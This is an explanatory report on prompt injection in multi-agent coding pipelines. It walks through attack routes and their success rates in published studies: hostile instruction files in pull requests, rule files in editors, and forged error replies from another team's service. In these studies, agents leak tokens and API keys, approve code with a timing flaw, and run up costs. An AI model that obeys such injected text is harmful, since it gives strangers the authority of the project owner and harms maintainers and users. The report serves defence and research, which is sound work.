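# Prompt injection and task hijacking in multi-agent AI pipelines for software development

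## What is prompt injection, and how do several AI agents build software together?

Prompt injection is a security weakness of software built on large language models. An attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction even though the attacker has no authority to give one. If the model can only produce text, the harm is mostly limited to that text. But software teams now give models a command line, a copy of the source code and often passwords, and have several models work together on one task. A stranger can then cause a change to a product by writing a sentence in a public bug report.

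### How a coding agent works

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell (a command line), a file editor or a web browser, in a loop to pursue a goal. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are both harnesses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer that supplies the tools and manages the model's input.

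The loop starts when the harness assembles a prompt. In Codex, the user's request sits at the bottom of the prompt, below details such as the working directory and the contents of any AGENTS.md, a file of standing guidance kept with the code, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a command or open a file. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, repeating this until the model produces a reply. When the user writes again, the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains. The context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, limits how long the prompt can get. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single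 turn, so the harness also has to manage what stays in the window.

The user's own words may therefore be a small part of what the model reads. A hostile sentence can also influence the model more than once, because the model rereads it with each later prompt until the harness drops it.

The harness also controls which tool calls run without a person's consent. A cautious setting requires approval before each command. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, notes that many developers turn this approval step off, so the agent acts with all of the developer's own permissions. The programmer Simon Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which reduces requests for approval, the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Developers' permissions tend to be wide. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten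 the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their work, and that a compromised assistant can use those privileges to reach production systems.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A harness can track where a piece of text came from and who could have written it. The model, however, receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, and Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its origin. Developers can mark outside text and train models to give it less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

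The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a text but followed a contrary instruction in the text instead. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks, but it made no difference. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a program carelessly builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and get the database to run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for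 instruction and input, but injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that such a fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, went further in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. A database treats commands and data differently by design, but a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the two flaws similar because in both an attacker delivers instructions through a data channel. The disagreement is more about the analogy than the facts, since NIST also holds that current defences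 do not give full protection.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two uses of prompt injection on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. In these attacks the user was the attacker, which makes them direct prompt injection. Three months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, placed instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve on someone else's behalf, such as a web page. They showed that this indirect prompt injection worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion engines. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, a comparison that is almost literal for a model that can run shell commands.

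In jailbreaking, the user attacks the model to get output that its makers trained it to refuse, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the vendor that doesn't concern them. Usage varies, though, and NIST classes jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack. An attacker can also put a jailbreak inside an indirect injection.

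A successful injection results in task hijacking, in which the agent works on the attacker's goal instead of the user's or alongside it. Hijacking is easy to overlook when the agent does both, because a user who receives the bug fix they asked for has little reason to check what else the agent did.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its stated goal, alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. The success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of trials, while the strongest new attack the testers developed against that model succeeded in 81%. Because of this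 gap, researchers use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attacker goals, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

That model is long out of date, but its successors can still be hijacked. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. One success among thousands of attempts is a low threshold, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

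### How teams of agents divide the work

A pipeline is a chain or team of agents and ordinary programs that takes a software task from request to finished code. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 studies of such teams. Frameworks like MetaGPT and ChatDev split a large job into parts that one agent can handle, and give each agent a role with its own duties and limits.

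*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) classifies common multi-agent systems partly by how they decide which agent acts next. In some, the designer sets the order in advance. In others, a central agent called an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to subagents and chooses the next subagent after reading the last one's report. More elaborate systems, such as Magentic-One, add a task ledger, a separate running record that the orchestrator uses to check that the work is still on course. Products mix these patterns. According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code reports only to the agent that started it, while an experimental feature called agent teams has a lead agent, a shared task list and direct messages between teammates.

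In every arrangement that Triedman and colleagues describe, each agent sees part of what the others have done. They distinguish the data that agents exchange (the content of the work) from the metadata (status reports, error messages and notes on progress). Metadata makes an orchestrator useful because it lets the orchestrator respond to problems. If a subagent reports that a file will not open, for example, the orchestrator can try another way. But an outsider who can shape that report can influence which agent runs next and what it has to do, which is called control-flow hijacking. In a fixed sequence, the models don't choose the next agent, but Triedman and colleagues managed to hijack systems of that kind too.

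### An example pipeline

Anyone can submit text to a public software project through issues and pull requests. An issue is a bug report or a request. A pull request is a proposed code change that waits for review before someone merges it into the main copy. Changes trigger CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automatic jobs that build, test and release the software. Some of these jobs have access to passwords because they have to log in to the services where they publish.

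Less obvious channels include instruction files and runtime feedback. An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md sits in the repository, and the harness loads it as standing guidance. A pull request can alter it like any other file, and once somebody merges the change, it influences later sessions. OWASP therefore wants teams to review these files as strictly as their CI/CD configuration. Runtime feedback consists of the error messages, test results, logs and service replies that a running program returns to an agent. OWASP counts crafted error messages among the routes for injection.

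Suppose a company maintains a public code library, and a user opens an issue because a file makes the library crash. A triage agent reads the issue and writes a summary. An orchestrator reads the summary and assigns the repair to a coder, which opens a pull request. A reviewer examines the change and a tester runs it. If both approve, the orchestrator merges the change, and the merge starts a release job that publishes a new version. The company has left out the human approval that OWASP recommends before any merge of AI-written code.

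| Part of the pipeline | What it reads | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Issues and comments, which anyone can write | An account on the issue tracker | Label issues, post public comments, send summaries to the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Triage summaries, the instruction file, reports from the other agents | The task ledger and the right to merge | Start agents, assign tasks, merge approved changes |
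| Coder | Its assignment, the issue, the repository, the instruction file, web documentation, error messages | Write access to a working copy, read access to the company's private code | Edit files, run commands, install packages, open pull requests |
| Reviewer | The changed lines, the pull request's description and comments | The right to approve | Approve a change or send it back |
| Tester | The changed code, test results, logs | A password for a test database | Run the code, report a pass or a failure |
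| Release job (an ordinary program) | The merged code and its own configuration | The publishing password and the signing key | Build and publish a new version |

The triage agent constantly reads text from strangers but can do little harm by itself. The release job could do the most harm, but it has no language model to manipulate with injected instructions. An attacker who wants the company to publish altered code therefore has to work through the chain of agents between them, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The record of where the text came from tends to get lost along the way. By the time the coder receives its assignment, two agents have reworded the stranger's text, and the assignment looks like any other order from the orchestrator unless the designers made sure that record was passed along.

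### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Such an attacker relies on what security researchers call a confused deputy, a trusted party that someone else tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Triedman and colleagues trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The stranger in the example cannot merge code, but the orchestrator can, and it acts on reports that the stranger may have influenced. OWASP applies the term to review agents that run inside CI/CD and read pull requests from outsiders while they have access to an organisation's secrets. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that designers should therefore limit what a fooled model can do and avoid using one where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

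Willison's lethal trifecta tests for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The last condition is very easy to meet because any web request can do this, even one that loads an image. His software development example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests, so one tool met all three conditions.

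The coder in the example also meets all three conditions in Willison's test: it can read the company's private code, it reads the issue, and it can run commands that reach the web. The triage agent does not, because it has no access to private data. But if the orchestrator lets the triage agent ask the coder questions to improve its answer to the user, private code could reach a public comment even after the coder is cut off from the web. A team that applies the test to one agent at a time will miss this, so it makes sense to apply it to the whole pipeline.

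Even then, the test covers only part of the danger. NIST separates attacks on privacy from attacks on integrity, in which the system produces what the attacker wants. An attacker who gets a weakness into the library's next version doesn't need private data or a secret way to send it out, because the release job will deliver the weakened version to every user who updates.

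## What happens when an agent automatically reviews code from strangers?

The reviewer in the example pipeline reads pull requests that anyone can open, often before a person has looked at them. Many real projects run such a reviewer as a CI/CD job on GitHub. Microsoft (2026) describes the pattern these products share, in which an event such as a new pull request starts the job, text from that event goes into the model's prompt, and the job acts on the model's answer. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven named attacks on this arrangement, using Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent Cline. At least one attack worked against each agent.

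In Isbarov and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a stranger with a GitHub account. The attacker cannot change the main branch, read the project's stored secrets or administer the repository, but can open issues, post comments and submit pull requests from a fork (a personal copy of the project). The agent starts automatically when such a contribution arrives, without prior human approval. The researchers chose this setting because automated review is most useful there, and they acknowledge that not every project works this way.

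### Why the tests ran on live repositories

For each run, the researchers' program created a new public repository and installed a workflow, a file that defines an automatic job. It then opened a pull request or issue containing the attack, and GitHub ran the job as it would for any customer. The program checked what had changed, for example whether a public comment now contained an access token, and then deleted the repository. The GitHub workflows were the vendors' own, except that the Gemini job used a more privileged trigger, which Google documents with a security warning.

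Earlier benchmarks mostly simulate an agent's tools, so when the agent asks to run a command, the test software returns a made-up result. This works poorly for CI/CD jobs, where an attack depends on details such as which credentials an earlier step left on the disk and which network connections the machine allows. To compare simulated results with live ones, Isbarov and colleagues built ten attack tasks into three simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They had results from all three simulators and a live run for 69 combinations of attack, model and user task. The attack succeeded live in 14 of these. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. In a typical miss, the model obeyed the attacker and looked for a token, but the simulated machine had none, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack.

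Simulations can also overstate the risk. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think up attacks, and it proposed placing instructions in the error message of a failing test, which a repair agent would later read in the job's log. When they tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they tried it from a stranger's fork, the repair job never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the job checks for, a rule that a simulation would probably not include.

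The figure of 10 in 14 is not a general error rate for AgentDojo, which its makers did not design for this purpose. Six of the ten attack tasks depended on things that exist only on a real GitHub machine, so AgentDojo was likely to miss many attacks. The sample is also small, and a 95% interval for the share missed runs from about 45% to 88%. An earlier version of the paper counted 80 live successes among 100 combinations, and AgentDojo missed 57 of those successes. Leaving out 31 combinations cannot reduce 80 successes to 14, so the researchers must also have changed how they determined the live results. AgentDojo missed 71% of the live successes in both versions.

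### How an unmerged file gets the owner's authority

The central finding concerns instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. It depends on the order in which a review job does things:

1. A stranger opens a pull request that adds or alters an instruction file.
2. GitHub prepares a trial merge of the contribution with the main branch. The job's checkout step copies this trial merge to the machine where the agent will run.
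3. The harness starts in that folder, looks for an instruction file by name and finds the stranger's version.
4. The harness loads the file as guidance from the project, before the agent reads the pull request itself.

Nobody has approved the file at this point, and none of these steps compares it with the owner's version. Anthropic's GitHub action, the ready-made component that runs Claude Code in such jobs, even included an instruction to "always read and follow" the file. The pull request's description enters the prompt as ordinary task input, and recent models are fairly good at refusing suspicious requests there.

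The difference matters because model providers rank the parts of a prompt. OpenAI uses five roles, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and trains its models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict. The harness assigns each piece of text a role. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 12 harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and found no uniform practice. In all 12, they moved hostile text from a low-ranking source to a higher-ranking one, for example by getting an agent to save it in a memory file that the harness would load later. An attacker who submits a pull request can skip that step and supply the file directly.

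Isbarov and colleagues used paired controls to check that the route, not the wording, made the difference. A request for the API key that the job uses to pay for its model worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in all five runs when it was in GEMINI.md, but the identical request failed in all five when it was in the pull request's description. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite two attacks in ten ways each and tested the rewrites on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked from CLAUDE.md and failed from the description. These controls compare the two routes as a whole, including the words the harness uses to introduce the file, so they can't isolate which part of the treatment makes the model comply.

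### Results by model

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the tests on Cline and an attack that only runs up the project's bill.

| Model | Attacks in descriptions and issues | Attacks in instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
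| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models obeyed attacks in instruction files, while six refused every attack in descriptions and issues. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had obeyed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both, so better models may not solve the problem. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend.

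Each combination of attack and model had five runs, and the attack either succeeded in all five or failed in all five. The sharp contrasts in the table are therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but the true success rates remain uncertain. By the paper's interval method, five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 43%. An attack that works one time in ten would fail five times in a row more often than not, and a stranger can keep trying by opening more pull requests. The zeros also apply only to the attacks tested. An attacker who develops new ones specifically against Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 may do better, as the testers did in the NIST study.

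The researchers repeated two attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code, using review jobs they wrote themselves around Claude Code. The results on GitLab matched those on GitHub, but one route gave a different result on Hugging Face. The researchers did not test GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo, and they warn against extending their findings to platforms they did not test.

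### Leaked credentials and missed flaws

The attacks cause two kinds of harm. One is the theft of credentials. By default, the checkout step saves the job's GitHub token, a temporary password for the repository, on the machine where the agent runs. An agent with a command line can find the token and post it in a public comment. Anthropic's *Security* page for its GitHub action explains that the token expires when the job ends, so a thief has to use it before then.

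An API key is more valuable because it works until somebody replaces it. Gemini CLI hides its key from the commands that the agent runs, but agents that followed a hostile GEMINI.md recovered it from another process. This attack needs the privileged trigger, since GitHub withholds stored secrets from the ordinary jobs that a stranger's pull request starts. That protection also prevents a reviewer from starting in those jobs if its own API key is a stored secret. Isbarov and colleagues therefore call the privileged trigger the natural choice for projects that want fully automatic review of outside contributions.

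The other kind of harm requires no credential and no forbidden action. In this test, the pull request added a module that protects a website from forged requests by checking a secret token. The module compared tokens with an ordinary equality test, which stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker can measure response times to work out the token one byte at a time, which reduces the number of guesses from 2²⁵⁶ to about 8,192. A comment in the code falsely described the comparison as safe. Claude spotted the flaw when the pull request contained no instruction file. When the researchers added a CLAUDE.md that put such problems out of scope for the reviewer, Claude approved of the token comparison and raised only points unrelated to security.

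This second harm is harder to detect. The agent read some files and posted a review, as it was supposed to, so a monitor that looks for unusual commands or network traffic would not flag it. The maintainer gets a reassuring review of code that contains a vulnerability. Because a missed flaw leaves no trace in the repository, the researchers had a language model judge these reviews and then checked every verdict by hand.

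Even without an instruction file, a fake notice in the pull request's description made GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models overlook the flaw. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports a related weakness, that AI reviewers miss known vulnerabilities because of how the text accompanying a pull request is framed. Removing that text recovered all the relevant missed detections. This fix also has a drawback, because a reviewer without the description knows less about what the change is for.

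The study also included two less subtle attacks. In the first, anyone who could comment on an issue could start the Cline agent, which then posted a list of the owner's private repositories. In the second, an oversized pull request made agents from all four providers do expensive work. In the Claude test, it cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused, so the attack is mainly a nuisance unless the attacker sends a great many pull requests.

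### What the countermeasures stop

Isbarov and colleagues repeated nine of the attacks under several defences, leaving out the two that use issues. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation. The fractions below describe these attacks and do not estimate the chance that an arbitrary attack will succeed.

| Configuration | Attacks that still succeeded | Utility |
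|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 9 of 9 | No added restriction |
| Checkout does not store the token | 6 of 9 | No expected loss |
| Agent has no shell commands | 5 of 9 | Loss where a review needs a shell |
| Low-cost combination | 2 of 9 | Less costly than the full combination |
| Full combination | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 tasks completed |

The researchers recommend adding one line to tell the checkout step not to store the token in every repository, with or without an AI agent. This removes the token that several attacks try to steal. Six attacks remain because the change does not protect the Gemini API key, which comes from elsewhere, or prevent the four manipulated reviews and the inflated bill.

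Removing the agent's access to shell commands blocks credential theft more broadly, because the agent cannot search for credentials even if it accepts the instruction to do so. The main remaining risk is manipulated reviews, which only require the agent to read and write. But some legitimate reviews also need a shell, for instance to run a test. The restriction may also be incomplete, since an agent that can still write files could leave something harmful for another program to run later.

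Neither setting helps a reviewer that has accepted false guidance. A configuration must also keep the contribution's instruction files away from the agent to reduce the number of successful attacks to two. A job can delete those files before the agent starts, or it can refuse pull requests that change them, though this also rejects some honest updates. A stranger can still put a false claim in the description, which the reviewer normally has to read, or submit an enormous description.

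The full combination stopped all nine attacks, but two of the five legitimate tasks failed under it. For manipulated reviews, the most dependable setting starts the agent only for trusted authors. The researchers concede that this works "by refusing service rather than hardening the reviewer". Projects that depend on outside contributions would lose automated review of the code they wanted it for. They can instead have a person check what the agent approves, or let the agent comment but not merge. Then a misleading review can't put code into the product by itself, although it can still mislead the person who reads it.

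Filtering out instruction files also takes maintenance. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from another type of file in the repository, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as routes for injection, but a filter that checks only for .md files would miss them. Vendors decide which files their agents follow, so a filter that covers all of them today may miss some in the next release.

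### Defaults that vendors have changed

Several vendors have since tightened their defaults. Anthropic's action now replaces some of a pull request's configuration files with the owner's versions before Claude Code starts. One reason is that in older versions of the action, a configuration file in a pull request could make the job run an attacker's program, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. By April 2026, the action replaced a CLAUDE.md in the top folder but not those in subfolders, as the contributor mahangu (2026) pointed out when proposing a correction. Replacing the file instead of deleting it keeps the owner's guidance available to the reviewer. In April 2026, Google stopped Gemini CLI from automatically trusting the folder it works in during CI/CD jobs, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

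The privileged trigger was a problem long before AI reviewers. GitHub explains in its documentation that a job that runs a stranger's code with access to the project's secrets can leak them. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout step to refuse code from forks in such jobs unless the owner opts out. The change does not affect jobs that use the ordinary trigger, and the new check does not detect code that a workflow fetches by other means.

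By contrast, GitHub (2026) announced in July that its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, would start reading instruction files from the contributor's branch instead of the branch that the change would merge into. This is meant to let developers try out new review instructions without merging them first, but it also means that an unapproved file can guide the review of the pull request that contains it. A firewall now limits Copilot's network access by default, which should make data theft harder. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's reviews also don't count towards required approvals unless somebody configures them to. Neither measure would stop a hostile file from making the reviewer overlook a flaw. *GitInject* did not cover Copilot code review, so its results don't establish how often such an attack would work.

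The risk depends largely on who can start the agent. Anthropic's action responds only to users with write access to the repository, so strangers cannot start it unless the owner relaxes that rule. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports an explicit check of the caller's identity in only 21 of 1,033 AI-assisted actions. Of 881 workflows in which untrusted text could reach an agent, 56 had an effective guard of their own, and 335 benefited from a guard in the action they used.

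### Rule files in code editors

Instruction files, which some editors call rule files, can also cause trouble on a developer's own computer. Developers often copy them from public collections. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test of this risk called AIShellJack. They took five rule files from a popular collection and inserted instructions to carry out harmful actions, 314 in all, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods real intruders use. Then they asked the agent in one of two editors, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, to reorganise a codebase according to the rules.

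When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 67% to 84% across five projects. On one of those projects, the rate was 69% in Cursor and 52% in Copilot when both used Claude 4 Sonnet, and 41% in Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates apply to editors with every approval step switched off. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if the command did not achieve its full effect. In a manual check of a sample, about 90% of the successful attacks had completed the harmful action. Liu and colleagues argue that approval steps would not solve the problem. In a separate test, they asked the agent to write the harmful commands into the project's code instead of running them, and it did so in 277 of 314 cases. Such commands run when the developer next starts the program, and few people would think of starting a program as approving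 a command.

*GitInject* tested a few attacks five times each and compared routes, while AIShellJack tested hundreds of attacks once each through a single route. AIShellJack therefore better shows the range of harmful actions an agent will carry out, but it can't establish whether agents complied because of the rule file's status. Wording also mattered more in the editors than in *GitInject*. In a smaller test of 20 attacks on the editors, 15 succeeded with the standard text, but at most one did after the researchers removed the part that presented the action as compulsory. All the rewrites in *GitInject* worked, though a model had written them to preserve the attack.

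Attackers can also use a rule file to influence the code that an agent writes. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers files that make an agent import a malicious package in place of a particular legitimate one. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested vaguer instructions, which presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering practice. They gave 36 programming tasks in C and C++ to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to another harness, OpenCode, with two open-weight models. Compared with runs without a file, the share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. In 30 of 204 paired comparisons, only one solution was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written under the hostile file.

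This result is compatible with the others. A reviewer told not to report one type of flaw has a narrow instruction that is easy to follow, whereas these files contained arguments for a general style of programming. The models were also newer than those in *GitInject*. With one attempt per task, the study could not distinguish a change of fewer than six tasks from chance, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

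The same experiment tested whether a developer would find out about the file. Claude Code mentioned it in about two thirds of its final messages, and once warned that it had left out safety checks because the file told it to. OpenCode's models rarely mentioned the file in their final messages. Their reasoning described it as an attack in 18 sessions, but only four of the final messages from those sessions named it. Suspicion did not reliably protect the code either. In one of those sessions, the model decided to disregard the file but still produced an insecure solution to a task it had solved securely without the file.

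## Can one team's error messages steer another team's agent?

Error messages reach the model as tool output, the lowest of OpenAI's five roles, so they have less authority than instruction files. But a debugging agent can't ignore them, because its job is to find out why something failed and make whatever changes are needed. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who controls one part of a software project can use error messages to reach the computer of someone working on another part.

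In a large project, one team may run the backend, the service that stores and checks data, while another builds the frontend that users see, and others handle tests or deployment. Each team's component has the authority to report its own state, so if the backend rejects a request because a field is missing, the frontend team's agent is right to believe it. But the backend team has no authority over the frontend team's files, passwords or login keys. In a CARI (cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection) attack, the attacker adds a false repair step to an error reply. The frontend agent has access to those files and keys, and it carries out the step while debugging, which makes it another confused deputy.

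Fu and colleagues call this "direct" injection because a running component sends the text in reply to the agent, instead of leaving it in a file for the agent to find. In the usual terminology it is still indirect, because the attacker is not the user. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) had already introduced a benchmark with 150 cases of false error messages from malicious tools. *CARI* mainly adds the boundary between teams and a comparison of the same text in different positions.

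### Ten attacks on a to-do list

The researchers built the same small to-do list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust. In each trial, an agent had to find out why a test of the connection between frontend and backend was failing. The attacker controlled only the backend's replies, which were normal until the agent triggered a particular failure. The backend then returned an explanation of the failure and a supposed fix that served the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action, for example if a fake API key reached a server the researchers had set up. Describing the action or printing a command did not count.

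Five of the ten attacks collected or sent out information, such as network settings or credentials. Four changed the development environment, such as by installing a package or deleting the record of what the agent had done. The last one made the agent repeat its work. Each attack was tried 15 times for every combination of five models and four languages, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%). They succeeded least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%). The least successful attack, which added the attacker's key to a list of authorised logins, worked in 80.3% of its trials.

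These trials tested a narrower range of conditions than their number suggests. They used ten attack messages, with small adjustments for each language, and one tiny application. The average rates for the four languages were within 1.6 percentage points of each other, so the language hardly mattered, and the four versions added little independent evidence. All five models were smaller or older than the leading models of October 2026. They ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, with nobody approving their actions.

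Fu and colleagues also did not tell the agents that the experiment assigned the backend to a different team. The results therefore show that these agents did not infer the boundary on their own. The results do not show whether an agent would respect the boundary if its harness marked each reply with the team it came from.

### The same text in three places

To separate the effect of position from that of wording, the researchers took three of the ten attacks and placed the identical text of each in a debugging document in the project, in a log about the current failure, or in the backend's reply to the agent's own failed request. Every task included an instruction to look at the relevant source, so the text entered the model's context in every trial. Each figure below comes from 45 trials.

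| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error reply | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and wording cannot explain them because it did not change. The contrast is clearest for API key theft, which never worked when the hostile text was in the document but worked in 93.3% of trials with either model when it was in the error reply. A test that only puts hostile text in files could therefore seriously mislead a developer about how an agent will behave while it is debugging.

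Moving the text into an error reply changes several things at once, though. The reply comes straight after the agent's own action, concerns the failure the agent has to fix, and comes from the component most likely to have information about the cause. A running backend can also repeat its message whenever the agent retries, so some agents may have read the text more often in that condition. The researchers also wrote the text as a diagnostic message, which looks natural in an error reply but odd in a manual, so text written to suit a manual might succeed more often there. The comparison between the log and the error reply is more informative because a diagnostic message fits both, and success was still at least 40 percentage points higher with the error reply.

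The experiment doesn't show that files are safe, since the document was ordinary project material and not an instruction file.

A smaller study partly supports this result. In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) tested four models by placing the same instructions in a tool's error replies and in its successful replies. On average, the models followed the instructions in 50% of the error replies and 16.7% of the successful ones. But the 50% figure reflects a single error message, which two of the four models obeyed, and one model, Qwen3-Coder, followed the instructions more often in successful replies. The study is too small to show how large the effect is or how many models share it.

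### Results on Codex and Claude Code

Fu and colleagues then tried the attacks on two commercial products, Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used only the Python application, with 150 trials per product. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. In the research harness, the rates for the same models on the same application were 84.7% and 98.0%. Moving to a product thus lowered the success rate much more for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (39.3 percentage points) than for GPT-5.4-mini (23.4 points).

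The averages combine very different results. On both products, the agent revealed its network address and deleted its own history in every trial, but it never changed file permissions or added the attacker's login key. These zeros are only partly reassuring, because when the researchers reworded three attacks that had mostly failed, the new versions succeeded in 33% to 73% of trials. At least some of the products' resistance therefore depended on how the attacks were worded, and the actions themselves were still possible.

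According to the paper, both products ran in their default configuration, which let the agent run commands and contact local test servers without human approval. This is hard to reconcile with the vendors' descriptions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex has no network access by default, can write only within its workspace, and must ask before going further. Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The two success rates are for agents that could act without asking. Stricter settings would probably have stopped some of the attacks, especially those that send data out.

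However, human approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. Those attempts did not imitate error replies from a colleague's service, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would perform against CARI.

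Patel and Pai's attacks failed completely on Codex with GPT-5.5 and on Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute this partly to the agents having another way to search the code, so an error from the attacker's search tool did not hold them up. In *CARI*, the failing test was the task itself, and the agent could not simply work around it.

### What a running service adds

An attacker who controls a running service can send text repeatedly and adapt it to what the agent has done, whereas one who plants text in a file has to write it in advance.

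Repeated delivery can waste a lot of computation. In one of the ten attacks, the backend tells the agent to retry after every attempt, up to a number of retries that the attacker chooses. Ordinary debugging runs averaged about 6,000 tokens, while successful attacks with 100 retries averaged about 12 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. Going from 50 retries to 100 more than doubled the token use for every model, probably because each call includes the growing history. These averages exclude trials in which the agent refused, and the research harness had no step limit. A cap on steps or spending would end the loop much earlier. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had already described a malicious tool server that draws agents into long, resource-intensive series of calls but still lets them finish the task, which makes the waste harder to notice.

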